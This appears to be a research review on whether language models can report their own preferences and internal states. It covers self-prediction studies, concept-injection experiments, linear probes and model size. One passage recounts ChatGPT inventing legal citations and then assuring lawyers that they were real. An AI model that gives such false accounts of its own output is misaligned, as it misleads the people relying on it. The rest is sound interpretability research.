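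Such a simple change suggests an explanation that involves little self-knowledge. A vector that represents risk could make a model both choose gambles and say "risk" when asked what it prefers. The report would be accurate and would depend on the same change as the behaviour, but the model wouldn't have examined its own choices. Researchers could check this by asking the same model whether other people prefer risk or safety. If it said "risk" for everyone, its answer about itself would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

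The ability was also specific to each habit. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model separately on risky choices and insecure code, the vectors for the two habits were almost unrelated. Using one habit's vector on questions about the other produced a correct self-description only about 10% to 22% of the time. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning had switched on a general ability for self-description.

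### When the outsider is nearly a twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a different explanation for the insecure-code result. Pretraining text may already link such code with statements about writing dangerous code. They also criticise Binder and colleagues' comparison with outsiders. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because the two models differ in many ways. A fairer comparison would use an outsider almost identical to the model it was predicting.

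Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same text in a different order. The researchers measured each model's preference between paired sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk", in two ways. The direct preference was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The stated preference came from asking the model which sentence was better.

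A model's stated preferences followed its own direct preferences no more closely than those of a nearly identical model. If the model were using its own knowledge to answer, they should have followed its own more closely. On the grammar questions where models disagreed, the correlation between one model's stated preferences and any model's direct preferences, including its own, never exceeded 0.25. The correlation was generally higher for similar models, but it was no higher for a model compared with itself than that similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result.

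Asking models with at least 70 billion parameters about grammar gave more accurate judgments than using their probabilities, while for smaller models the probabilities were more accurate. Larger models' stated preferences also tended to match direct preferences better, both their own and other models'. When Song and colleagues looked only at the largest models, they still found no sign of privileged access. In this domain, larger models gave better answers about language without showing better access to themselves.

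This result may not extend to all self-knowledge. When asked which sentence is better English, a model has no particular reason to use its own probabilities. Some prompts asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce, but the main analysis averaged the results over all prompts. The models also had not been trained to predict their own behavior, whereas Binder and colleagues had given theirs thousands of examples.

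A near-twin is also a very demanding comparison, because it may run almost the same computation as the model it predicts. If the twin predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself, both may be guessing from general knowledge, or both may be simulating the model. Equal accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the model's self-reports were guesses. Lindsey reads the two studies together as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and treats this as a separate matter from introspection.

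A simpler case shows how easily guessing can pass for self-knowledge. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and a model can sometimes report its own temperature correctly after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that generally reported a low temperature when the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models also predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

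### Does the advantage grow with size?

Naphade and colleagues found that, without any special training, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021) on Introspect-Bench, their set of four tasks. However, the other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, and the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, so the result is compatible with Song and colleagues' explanation.

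Larger models did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7% over the four tasks and Qwen 3 235B averaged 65.1%, while Hermes 4 405B came last of the ten models with 55.8%. These models come from different developers, but within one family, GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini (66.3% versus 61.5%). One of the tasks, guessing a secret word from clues the model had written itself, did little to separate the models because almost all of them scored above 90%.

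Naphade and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 could partly foresee its choices in ethical dilemmas. When asked to predict what it would choose after long reasoning, it came closer to its eventual choice than when it answered immediately. But the instruction to predict may simply have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen 3 32B, the researchers found that this instruction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest led to a broader analysis. The same instruction might also have helped an outsider predict the model's choices.

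*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares model sizes more cleanly by using preferences that common sense can't reveal. The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen 3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For example, Prometheus might choose between two hotels that differ in features such as noise, room size and distance from the centre. Five random weights, each positive or negative, determined a character's preferences, so Prometheus might love noise and dislike large rooms. The training data included many choices but never the weights.

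In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it had weighted each feature, on a scale from −100 to 100. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these reported weights and the weights that best explained the model's choices.

Before any training, every model except the smallest was more faithful than chance, and larger models did better. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. Training on random preferences removed this shortcut. Models of all sizes learned the intended preferences, which had correlations of about 0.9 with their actual ones. But only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its new preferences faithfully. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had negative scores, meaning their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences.

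The ability to report came later than the ability to choose. In another training run with the 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation for choices had reached 0.82 after 1,000 steps, but faithfulness was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences.

A change in training moved this apparent size threshold. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers. When the researchers fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more faithful than when they fine-tuned all 40. Training only the later layers didn't help. The researchers think the layers that produce reports can use a preference only if it is stored early in the network. The model could apparently do the task, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the information in the wrong layers.

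Size didn't guarantee success either. Across 15 training set-ups with two Gemma 4 models, only the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with faithful reports, but another run of the same model learned the choices and reported them badly.

The experiment doesn't establish privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense, because an outsider that saw enough of the choices could also work out the weights. But the results do show that larger models didn't succeed just by guessing what people usually want.

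### Could a model of any size explain itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, by Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research, treats an explanation as another run of the model. A true explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. If the model can't access these while writing the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

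The paper's main example of the harm this can do is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were in well-known legal databases. Sarkar still thinks such text can help people think critically about an answer, as long as the interface warns them that the text isn't an explanation of the model.

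This argument applies to models of any size, but it assumes that a model cannot access the information it needs, and some of the results above challenge that assumption. The second run uses the same parameters as the first, so a model can repeat part of the computation and report the result. GPT-4o probably could not have predicted its changed behaviour if it had only been imitating how people talk about themselves.

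There is also evidence from inside the models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compared 32 pairs of fine-tuned models, one faithful and one unfaithful in each pair. The researchers estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to the models' choices and how much it contributed to their reports. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

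They then kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. So their reports and choices partly relied on the same weights, the kind of connection that Sarkar's argument rules out. But the two groups overlapped, and the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report has this connection to its choices.

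These replies work better for dispositions than for explanations of single answers. By repeating a computation, a model can predict what it would say, but not necessarily explain why. In the earlier example, where the word "greyish" changed a model's answer, the model would have had to work out what it would have said without that word. None of the experiments here shows a model doing this when a user asks for an explanation.

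People also have trouble explaining their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Sarkar acknowledges that everyday human explanations are useful even though they rarely mention the workings of the brain. By the same standard, a model that correctly reports how much weight it gives to noise when choosing a hotel has explained something about its behaviour, even if it can't identify which activations were responsible.

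## Can models report changes to their own activations, and does size decide it?

A self-report is easiest to check when the researcher created the state the model must report. Concept injection creates such a state by changing the model's activations without changing the text.

### How an injection works

The researcher first needs a pattern of activations that stands for a concept. For "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Repeating this with many other words gives an average, and subtracting the average removes whatever these prompts have in common:

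v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The result, v, is the concept vector. While the model reads a new prompt and writes its reply, Lindsey adds this vector to its activations at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one position in the text, and α sets the strength of the injection. The injection starts just before the question and continues until the reply ends.

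The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. It then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A reply counts as a success only if it is coherent, says yes before mentioning the injected concept, and identifies that concept correctly.

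The last condition excludes replies such as one where a model first wrote that it detected nothing, then inserted "amphitheaters" into an unrelated sentence, commented that this was odd, and changed its answer.

The injection also has to be the right strength. Models usually miss a weak injection, while a strong one dominates the reply. A strong injection of "dust" led a model to describe a faint speck of dust as if it were there. Sometimes the concept shapes the reply even though the model denies noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", a model reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

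### What Lindsey found in Claude

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models, the versions Anthropic offers to customers, reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for these successes. Injections did not make models answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward yes. An injection might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and saying "I detect a thought" would be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

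The model did better when told what might happen. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

The two highest-scoring models were also the most capable of the nine production models in the study. Among the other seven, scores did not follow capability closely. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes, so these results can't show how the ability changes with parameter count.

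Models built on the same base model can differ in how accurately they detect injections. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. Some often claimed to detect injections that weren't there, while others had far more correct detections than false alarms. The base models raised so many false alarms that none had a net score above zero.

Lindsey first published these results in October 2025, and the experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers can't repeat them on Claude because they have no access to its activations. Most later studies use open models, which anyone can download and alter.

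### When an injection changes every answer

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured how far the injection moved the model towards "yes":

shift = (yes score − no score) with injection − (yes score − no score) without injection

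The scores are logits, the numbers that a model turns into probabilities. The model was 97% accurate for strong injections at the earliest layer when any shift towards "yes" was counted as a detection.

The researchers then asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" under the same injections. At the setting that had given 97%, the shift was 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for these control questions. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the injection had changed how likely the model was to say yes, regardless of the question.

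The 97% is also misleading because the model still favoured "no" on average after an injection. It favoured "no" by 3.96 without one, and the injection reduced that by 3.19. At most of the later layers, injections moved both answers slightly towards "no".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, reports this bias in its main text. An appendix, however, cites the same correlation as evidence that the model's yes answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection, on the grounds that the control answers barely moved. The main text's reading is better, because without the bias the control answers would not have tracked the other answers so closely, and the earlier paper's tables list control shifts well away from zero.

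The follow-up suggests that the problem may not arise in large enough models, since Claude had passed a similar control. This is doubtful because, as described below, a model with 235 billion parameters showed a subtler version of the same bias, and some small models passed the simple control.

### A threshold or a gentle slope?

Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by showing the model ten sentences, injecting a concept into one and asking which sentence it was in. A general push towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular sentence. They also placed the injection in each sentence in turn, so a model that always chose the first would score 10%.

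Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded at both tasks only when the injection was at an early layer, and did no better than chance at later layers.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* extended these tests to three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. All but the 1-billion-parameter Llama beat chance on both tests. When the Gemma models compared injections of abstract concepts, their best accuracy rose with size, from about 85% to 90% to 95%. The paper concludes that introspection emerges reliably at 2 to 3 billion parameters. However, the 1-billion-parameter Llama was the only model below that range, and the study included no Gemma model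 that small.

Whether the Llama results look like a threshold depends on how one summarises them. The researchers tested each model at many settings, where a setting is one layer combined with one strength. The table shows the scores on the ten-sentence test before any special training:

| Model | Best setting (%) | Average over all settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3B | 100 | 14.4 |
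| Llama 8B | 100 | 16.8 |

Guessing would score 10%. At the best setting, the smallest model seems to lack the ability, while the other two seem to have it fully. On average, the ability seems to grow slightly with each step in size, and even the 8-billion-parameter model is not far above chance.

Both columns could be right. Suppose each model scored 100% at some settings and 10% at all the others. The 3-billion-parameter model's average of 14.4% would then mean that it succeeded at about 5% of settings, and the 8-billion-parameter model would have succeeded at about 8%. With four strengths and roughly ten layers, there are about 40 settings, so the smaller model would have succeeded at about two and the larger at about three. The larger model's advantage could come from a single extra setting.

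The best score shows whether a model can do the task under any of the tested conditions. The average also depends on which conditions the researchers chose. If they had tested only early layers, the average would probably have been much higher for the same models.

The best score is also biased upward, because picking the highest of many results favors lucky ones. Assuming 500 independent answers at each of the 24 settings, we would expect the smallest model's best score to be about 13% by chance alone, so its actual best of 15.4% is only weak evidence of ability.

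The study added vectors of the same length to every model, but a given length may disturb one model much more than another. The smallest model might therefore have succeeded at untested strengths. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since that model also failed in the six-model comparison, where strengths ranged from 1 to 250.

The paper's figure doesn't match the table. In the figure, the 3-billion-parameter model peaks at about 65%, the 8-billion-parameter model at about 88%, and the smallest at 20% or less. The figure also puts chance at 20%, which implies five sentences instead of ten. Five sentences should be easier, so the lower peaks are surprising. Some of the difference may be because the figure covers 1,000 concepts and the table covers only 50, but the paper doesn't explain it. In the figure, even the best scores rise with each step up in model size.

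When comparing strengths, the three Llama models averaged 30%, 42% and 44%. A model that ignored the injections would score 50%, because each pair of sentences appeared twice, with the strengths swapped. The injections evidently affected the smallest model's answers but often pushed them in the wrong direction. Its failure is probably not a fixed limit, since training later raised its accuracy at choosing the sentence far above chance.

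### Smaller models that can also answer "none"

The prompt in the ten-sentence test states that one sentence contains an injected thought, so the model doesn't have to detect whether an injection happened. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added that step in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt contains ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one word or at none, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". They score the first token of the answer, so the model can't get clues from its own reply and no second model is needed as a judge.

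| Model | Right position after an injection (%) | Right "none" without an injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

Random guessing among the ten positions would score 10% in the first column. The smallest model beat the 8-billion-parameter one on both measures, so 4 billion parameters are enough for this task. The models come from different families, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

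The scores are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the choice of labels mattered a lot. Llama found 72% of injections when the labels were digits in order but only 27% when they were number words in shuffled order. With shuffled digits, it reported an injection on 87% of trials that had none. The averages also overstate all three models' ability, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

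Two controls make simple explanations less likely. The models scored below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same length, so they were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked its position, so they were not just looking for a word that seemed out of place.

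Zou and colleagues also traced these answers to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, strongly affected whether the model reported an injection at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it gave.

The researchers tested this division by copying the heads' outputs between runs. When the first group's outputs came from a run with an injection at one word and the second group's from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the second group's position. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried the position. All three models had this arrangement, including the one with 4 billion parameters.

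### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied detection and naming separately in two of the largest open models, Qwen 3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion). They use "emergent" to mean that nobody trained the models for the task, not that only large models can do it.

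They injected 821 concepts and counted only coherent replies. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama raised none in 50. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of injections, while Llama, the larger model, detected 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. A model with partial information about the concept should sometimes have given a related word, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

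Three more experiments support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%. Detection improved less than naming at every layer, and the word alone never caused a false alarm.

In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. It detected injections almost as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, they counted how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, and right ones after up to about 43. Qwen may therefore have named the right concept because the continuing injection gradually pushed it towards that word, and not because it knew the concept when it said yes.

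Detection seems to depend on the direction of the change, even if the model can't translate that direction into a word. Random vectors failed in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Lindsey found they had to be much stronger than concept vectors, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only nine in 100.

The subtler bias mentioned above also appeared in these experiments. Both large models showed little of it on plain factual questions, but when the question more closely resembled the injection prompt, Qwen often said yes when it should have said no. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

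Qwen still answered yes more often to the real question at that setting, so the bias doesn't explain all of its detections. But Lindsey's control used unrelated questions, so it might have missed this kind of bias in Claude.

### How much of the naming comes from the injection itself?

A model may name an injected concept without self-knowledge, because adding a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any reply. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, often named injected words when they didn't have to decide whether there had been an injection. The researchers wrote the start of each reply, including the claim to have detected a thought. Mamba-3 then completed the sentence with the injected word in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99.

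Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, separated this effect from introspection in models that process both images and text. Under the same injection, they asked each model either about injected thoughts or for the first word that came to mind. If introspection adds anything, models should name the injected concept more often when asked about injected thoughts.

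| Model | Reports an injection (%) | Also names the exact concept (%) | Gives the concept as the first word that comes to mind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 |

Only Gemma 3 named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts. (A sixth model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, didn't follow the instruction to give the first word.) Qwen 3 VL 8B reported 61% of injections but almost never named the injected concept, much like the large models that Lederman and Mahowald tested.

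The newer Qwen 3.5 35B did worse than Gemma 3 27B despite having more parameters in total. But Qwen uses only about 3 billion of them for each word, while Gemma uses all 27 billion. By that count, Gemma is the largest model in the study, so the results don't rule out an effect of size.

None of the six models, including the one with 4 billion parameters, became more likely to say yes to unrelated questions during an injection. Small models therefore do not always show the bias toward saying yes that Hahami and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter model. The difference may come from where and how strongly the researchers injected the concept.

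Even Gemma's success depended on the image and the strength of the injection. On 35% of trials with a plain grey image, it detected and named the concept without reporting it as visible. This fell to 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. Stronger injections often made Gemma report the concept as visible in the image.

### Can models tell an injection from a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's test, the trials with an injection are also the only unusual ones, so a model could do well just by noticing that something was odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tests for this by adding a third kind of trial, in which nothing is injected but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a topic such as sushi.

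At first, they let the models choose only between "injected thought" and "no injected thought". The table shows how often three of them claimed an injection:

| Model | Normal trial (%) | Real injection (%) | Misleading prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a misleading prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, but they also reported injections after misleading prompts.

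The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, and the models still couldn't reliably tell injections from prompt manipulations. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B called a real injection an injection 40% of the time and a prompt manipulation 38% of the time. It was somewhat sensitive to the difference, since it claimed an injection on only 17% of trials with a misleading prompt and 12% of normal trials. The 8-billion-parameter Llama divided its answers about evenly among the three options after either kind of interference.

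This failure is hard to interpret. A model could have identified the misleading instructions just by reading the prompt carefully. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also acknowledges that a model might monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. A person can likewise notice a craving for sushi without remembering the advertisement that prompted it.

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires a model to represent its own processing. It gives the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. Zou and colleagues count detecting anomalies as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. A 4-billion-parameter model can introspect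 about injections by their standard, but no model of any size has yet been shown to do so by the stricter one.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a stronger case against another kind of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences about everyday conduct, with labels based on the activations each sentence produced. From these examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences, which seemed to require knowledge of their own activations. But simple classifiers given only the input words, before the model had processed them in context, did as well or better. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

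Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters had similar results, so the larger model had no advantage on this test. The objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection, so a classifier given only the words could do no better than guess.

### The same model can pass one test and fail another

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the prompt can hide or reveal a model's ability to report changes to its activations. They injected concepts into Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about them. To answer correctly, the model had to use traces the injection left in its stored activations.

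When the researchers explained only the set-up, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a summary of Lindsey's findings and a text explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The model detected injections better than chance even when the prompt didn't describe the mechanism. When asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, it reached 68% balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection), compared with 50% for guessing. Adding meaningless filler text to this prompt raised the score to 84%, the highest for any prompt.

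Some of these gains may reflect uncertainty instead of introspection. Injections also made the model up to 26 percentage points more likely to answer yes to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, this increase was larger than the increase for the question about injected concepts.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on two larger models. With the explanatory text, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. This suggests that size helps, although the smaller model is a version specialised for writing code. The text had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its score from 75.2% to 37.9%. If the researchers had tried only one of the two prompts, they would have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one model.

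Qwen 2.5 72B is also the model that never reported a real injection in the two-option test from *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The two studies used different prompts and injected concepts at different points, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" directly. These choices can evidently affect a model's ranking as much as its size does.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) compared Gemma 3 27B with Qwen 3 235B under seven prompts. On three of them, both models detected injections without false alarms, and Qwen, the larger model, detected more. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The larger model may therefore be more robust, but with only two models from different families, the difference could also come from their training.

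Macar and colleagues also edited Gemma's activations to remove a direction associated with refusing requests, because they suspected that post-training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. At one injection strength, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%, without changing the number of parameters. A standard test can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can detect, and the size of the underestimate may differ between small and large models.

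## When a small model cannot report on itself, is the information missing?

Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate without adding any parameters, so its activations must already have held information that was missing from its answers. A small model that fails to report on itself may have the same problem, or its activations may not represent the relevant fact at all. Better prompting could help in the first case but not in the second.

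Researchers compare the model's answer with the output of a linear probe that reads the same activations to tell whether the information is missing or the model fails to report it. If the probe is right and the model is wrong, the activations contained the information but the model did not express it in its answer.

### A small model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an example from a task that doesn't involve self-report in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They showed Qwen 3 0.6B premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

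The researchers then checked whether the numbers behind these answers separated valid conclusions from invalid ones. They used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one:

AUROC = P(valid scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation), even on logical structures it had not seen in training. The model's own output also contained most of the information. Its margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff between YES and NO by a fixed amount, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples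 in the prompt had almost the same effect.

This suggests three possible explanations when a model's answers are at chance. If the margin separates the cases, the cutoff is in the wrong place. If only the probe separates them, the information is in the activations but does not reach the output. If neither does, the information may be missing. The same small model seemed to lack the information when it had to check where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, a task on which the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

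On the logic task, the researchers also tested larger Qwen 3 models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with adjusted cutoff (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The probe shows that the smallest model already had most of the information needed to check an argument. If we look only at the written answers, that ability seems to appear somewhere between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

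Model size still made a difference. Before any post-training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was heavily biased towards answering yes, but the 4-billion-parameter model was not. The larger model was somewhat better at telling valid from invalid conclusions, but most of its advantage came from having its cutoff between yes and no in the right place.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) describes a similar gap between models' probabilities and their stated judgments on grammar questions. Song and colleagues also compared these two measures.

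### What a probe can't prove

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

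The comparison also favours the probe, because researchers train it on labelled examples that show which pattern of activations goes with which answer. The model usually has to connect the pattern to the words of the question without any examples.

Models can also fail to report information that has nothing to do with themselves, even when probes can detect it. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three questions about what a user's request would require, including whether it needed outside information and whether it would change something in the world. Probes classified between 92.5% and 94.8% of requests correctly on all three questions. The models did much worse when they had to classify the requests in words, even with four examples.

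### Eight models that could not report a change

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) made this comparison for self-reports, with more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While each model processed an ordinary test question, such as a maths problem, Ferrara altered part of its computation, usually the activations at layer 16. The model then had to report whether anything in its computation had changed.

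Each altered run had a matching sham run, with the same question but no alteration. Without sham runs, a model that always reported a change would look perfect. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC formula simplifies to

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F is the share of sham runs in which it does so. A model that always says yes has H = F = 1 and scores 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, H exceeded F by only 0.0014, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that the models' true advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points.

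All of those pairs came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In a smaller comparison of all eight models, these two failed in opposite ways. Qwen never reported a change in the altered runs it answered, while Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. That comparison, with only 508 usable pairs, also found no overall advantage over guessing. The 0.5-billion-parameter model contributed ten pairs because more than 80% of its replies were not in the requested format, so the study provides very little evidence about models that small.

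Ferrara trained probes on Qwen and Mistral only. At layer 16, the probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy on Qwen and 75.0% on Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. At later layers, closer to where the model forms its answer, they made no mistakes on the 48 test runs. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report one kind of alteration. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, which shows that the test can detect accurate self-reports when a model makes them.

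The unmodified Qwen expressed some of this information in its stated confidence. It denied any change in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that Ferrara could score, but its stated confidence in that denial averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one. This confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. Only one other model, GLM-4 9B, showed a hint of the same effect. Qwen's result resembles that of the model that always answered YES, whose margin varied although its answer never did.

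GLM-4 also complicates the overall result. It reported a change in 4 of 88 sham runs and 6 of 90 altered runs, but in 38% of runs where Ferrara added a random vector instead. Ferrara attributes such answers to general disturbance, since the model did not respond to the targeted alteration. The random vector may also have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, as Hahami and colleagues' injections did. If it didn't, GLM-4 could report one kind of change but not another, and the finding that models can't report changes would apply to fewer cases than the overall score suggests.

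### The probe succeeds long before the model does

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed OLMo 3 32B through pretraining. They chose this model because its developer has published copies saved at many stages. They tested the model on a nine-sentence version of Hahami and colleagues' test, in which random guessing would identify the altered sentence 11.1% of the time.

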